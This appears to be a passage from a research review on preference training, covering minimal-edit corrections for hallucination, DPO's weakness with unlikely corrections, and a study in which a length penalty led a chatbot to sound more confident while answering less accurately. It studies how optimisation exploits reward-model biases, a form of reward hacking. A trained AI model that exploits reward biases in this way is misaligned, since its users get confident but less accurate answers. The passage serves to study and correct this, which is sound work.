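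Yu and colleagues also found that about 200 corrections reduced errors as much as 2,200 ranked pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. This is the most direct evidence here that a model can learn more per example from small edits than from ordinary comparisons, though the two datasets may differ in more than their format. The effects on general helpfulness were mixed. Muffin's conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its complex reasoning score fell from 97.7 to 91.6.

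### Corrections that the model would not have written

A correction may contain words that the model would almost never choose. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that a model trained with DPO learns little from such corrections, including those in RLHF-V. DPO's score depends on the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before, so a very unlikely response can score highly while remaining very unlikely.

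Suppose β is 0.5 and training raises a corrected answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, while the rejected answer's probability stays the same. The margin rises by 0.5 × ln(1,000,000) = 6.9. The pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.001, so the model almost stops learning from the pair, even though it would still write the corrected answer only once in a million attempts.

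Every long answer has a tiny probability. If a model gives each word of a 64-word answer a 50% chance, the probability of the whole answer is about one in 18 quintillion. The argument therefore depends on how unlikely the corrected words are where they appear. A small edit has an advantage here over a complete rewrite because it keeps most of the model's own wording.

Yang and colleagues also use small edits, having GPT-4V change the wrong sentences in a model's answers as little as possible. They first fine-tune the model on the revised answers and on reference answers, which makes it more likely to produce the corrections, and then start DPO from the fine-tuned model. Trained on 4,800 examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate 13.3% lower on one benchmark and 5.4% lower on another than with the best earlier method, which used 16,000. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective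 Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports the related problem that a false word can remain the model's most likely choice after training on corrections from another source.

Creating pairs by damaging a good answer has a different weakness. Yang and colleagues point out that the model does not make the inserted errors itself, so lowering their probability does little to reduce its real mistakes. Fodeh and colleagues avoid this by basing most of their wrong records on the model's own errors.

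### When removing one bias makes something else worse

Training against a reward model raises a different problem, because the chatbot can learn to produce any response that scores well. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of correcting the reward for length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. The table gives averages over four runs at each setting.

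| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length | Accuracy on trivia questions | Average stated confidence | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 tokens | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 tokens | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 41% | 84% | 62% |

The larger penalty shortened responses by a sixth, but the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly. It also expressed slightly more confidence in its answers, and that confidence predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without the penalty had left accuracy and confidence nearly unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

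Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. Hedging also takes extra words, so a length penalty further rewards the chatbot for dropping its hedges. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much the reward model favoured confidence in the trained chatbot's responses. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence.

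### Why a test on fixed pairs can miss this

Tests of reliance use a fixed set of responses, but optimisation changes which responses the chatbot writes. In theory, training that maximises a reward R while holding the chatbot near its starting point leads to

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(R(y) / β).

A response that was rare at the start of training can become common if its score is high enough. Best-of-N sampling has a similar but smaller effect, because choosing the highest-scoring of 64 responses favours unusual ones that the reward model overrates.

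Correcting one bias can increase another, even if the reward model's weight on the second stays the same. Suppose quality, length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 among the starting chatbot's responses, and the reward gives each a weight of 1. Longer responses tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and better (0.3), while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, training raises average confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and average quality by 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. If a correction removes the reward for length, both rise by 1, so the chatbot becomes more confident and gives worse answers than it would under the original reward.

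The outcome depends on correlations among the chatbot's own responses, which may differ from those in a fixed test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can succeed, succeed with a side effect, replace one bias with another or overcorrect, depending only on the starting chatbot. Scores on the fixed test set are the same in all four cases, even if the test includes each response's true quality. The proof requires that the test responses come from a different distribution than the chatbot's. If they come from the starting chatbot, a developer can reweight them to estimate the outcome, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training changes the chatbot a lot.

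The researchers also tested a published correction called post-hoc reward calibration. It fits a curve of reward against length across many responses and subtracts the curve from each score. Averaged over five reward models, this reduced the size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval prompts. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and there the results were different:

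| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| Allen Institute, 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | −0.01 | +0.13 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | −0.02 | +0.07 |

On AlpacaEval, three of the four current reward models ended with a stronger correlation between reward and length than before, but in favour of shorter responses. On mathematics, all four ended with a stronger correlation in favour of longer responses.

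Differences between prompts can produce this result. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 120 tokens that both score 1, and another has responses of 300 and 320 tokens that both score 3. Length has no effect within each prompt, but across all four responses the score rises by about one point per 100 tokens. Subtracting that trend takes an extra 0.2 points from the longer response to each prompt, which creates a preference for the shorter one.

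The effect on the selected responses was small in most cases. Length-adjusted win rates against the uncorrected model's selections ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, and the largest fall in mathematical accuracy was 3.6 points. Better results came from a second correction, which removes the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long from short responses to the same prompt. It weakened the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts for all five models and raised the win rate above 50% for four.

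### What a test of minimal pairs would need

Lamparth and colleagues tested penalties and score corrections, but not minimal pairs. Their proof does not cover methods that retrain on different data, although they expect the same conclusion to hold there. In minimal pairs and ties, both responses answer the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot distort the comparison as they can in post-hoc calibration. Minimal pairs and ties could still leave a reliance on confidence, or on an unmeasured feature, that optimisation could exploit.

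An equivalent test would train reward models on ordinary data alone, on the same data plus minimal pairs, and, as a control, on the same data plus an equal number of extra ordinary pairs. Researchers would then optimise chatbots against each reward model, through best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and compare what the chatbots write. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting chatbots from different model families and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as the feature the developer meant to correct. Researchers would also need a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's biases, such as factual accuracy or whether code works.

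The test would also have to account for the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so it lets the chatbot move further from its starting point. In the worked example, adding an equal number of error-free minimal pairs made length matter less relative to content, but it also raised the weight on length by about 50%. If length and content are unrelated in the chatbot's responses, the new reward model would therefore push it about 50% harder towards long answers at the same β. Comparing chatbots that have moved equally far from their starting points would separate this effect from a change in the weight on length relative to content.

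Existing work supplies parts of such a test. The experiments with RRM, CROME and Kim and colleagues' equal-length pairs examined responses written or selected under the new reward, but mainly measured length and win rates. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning and found that no paper reported enough to rule out that its method had replaced one bias with another.
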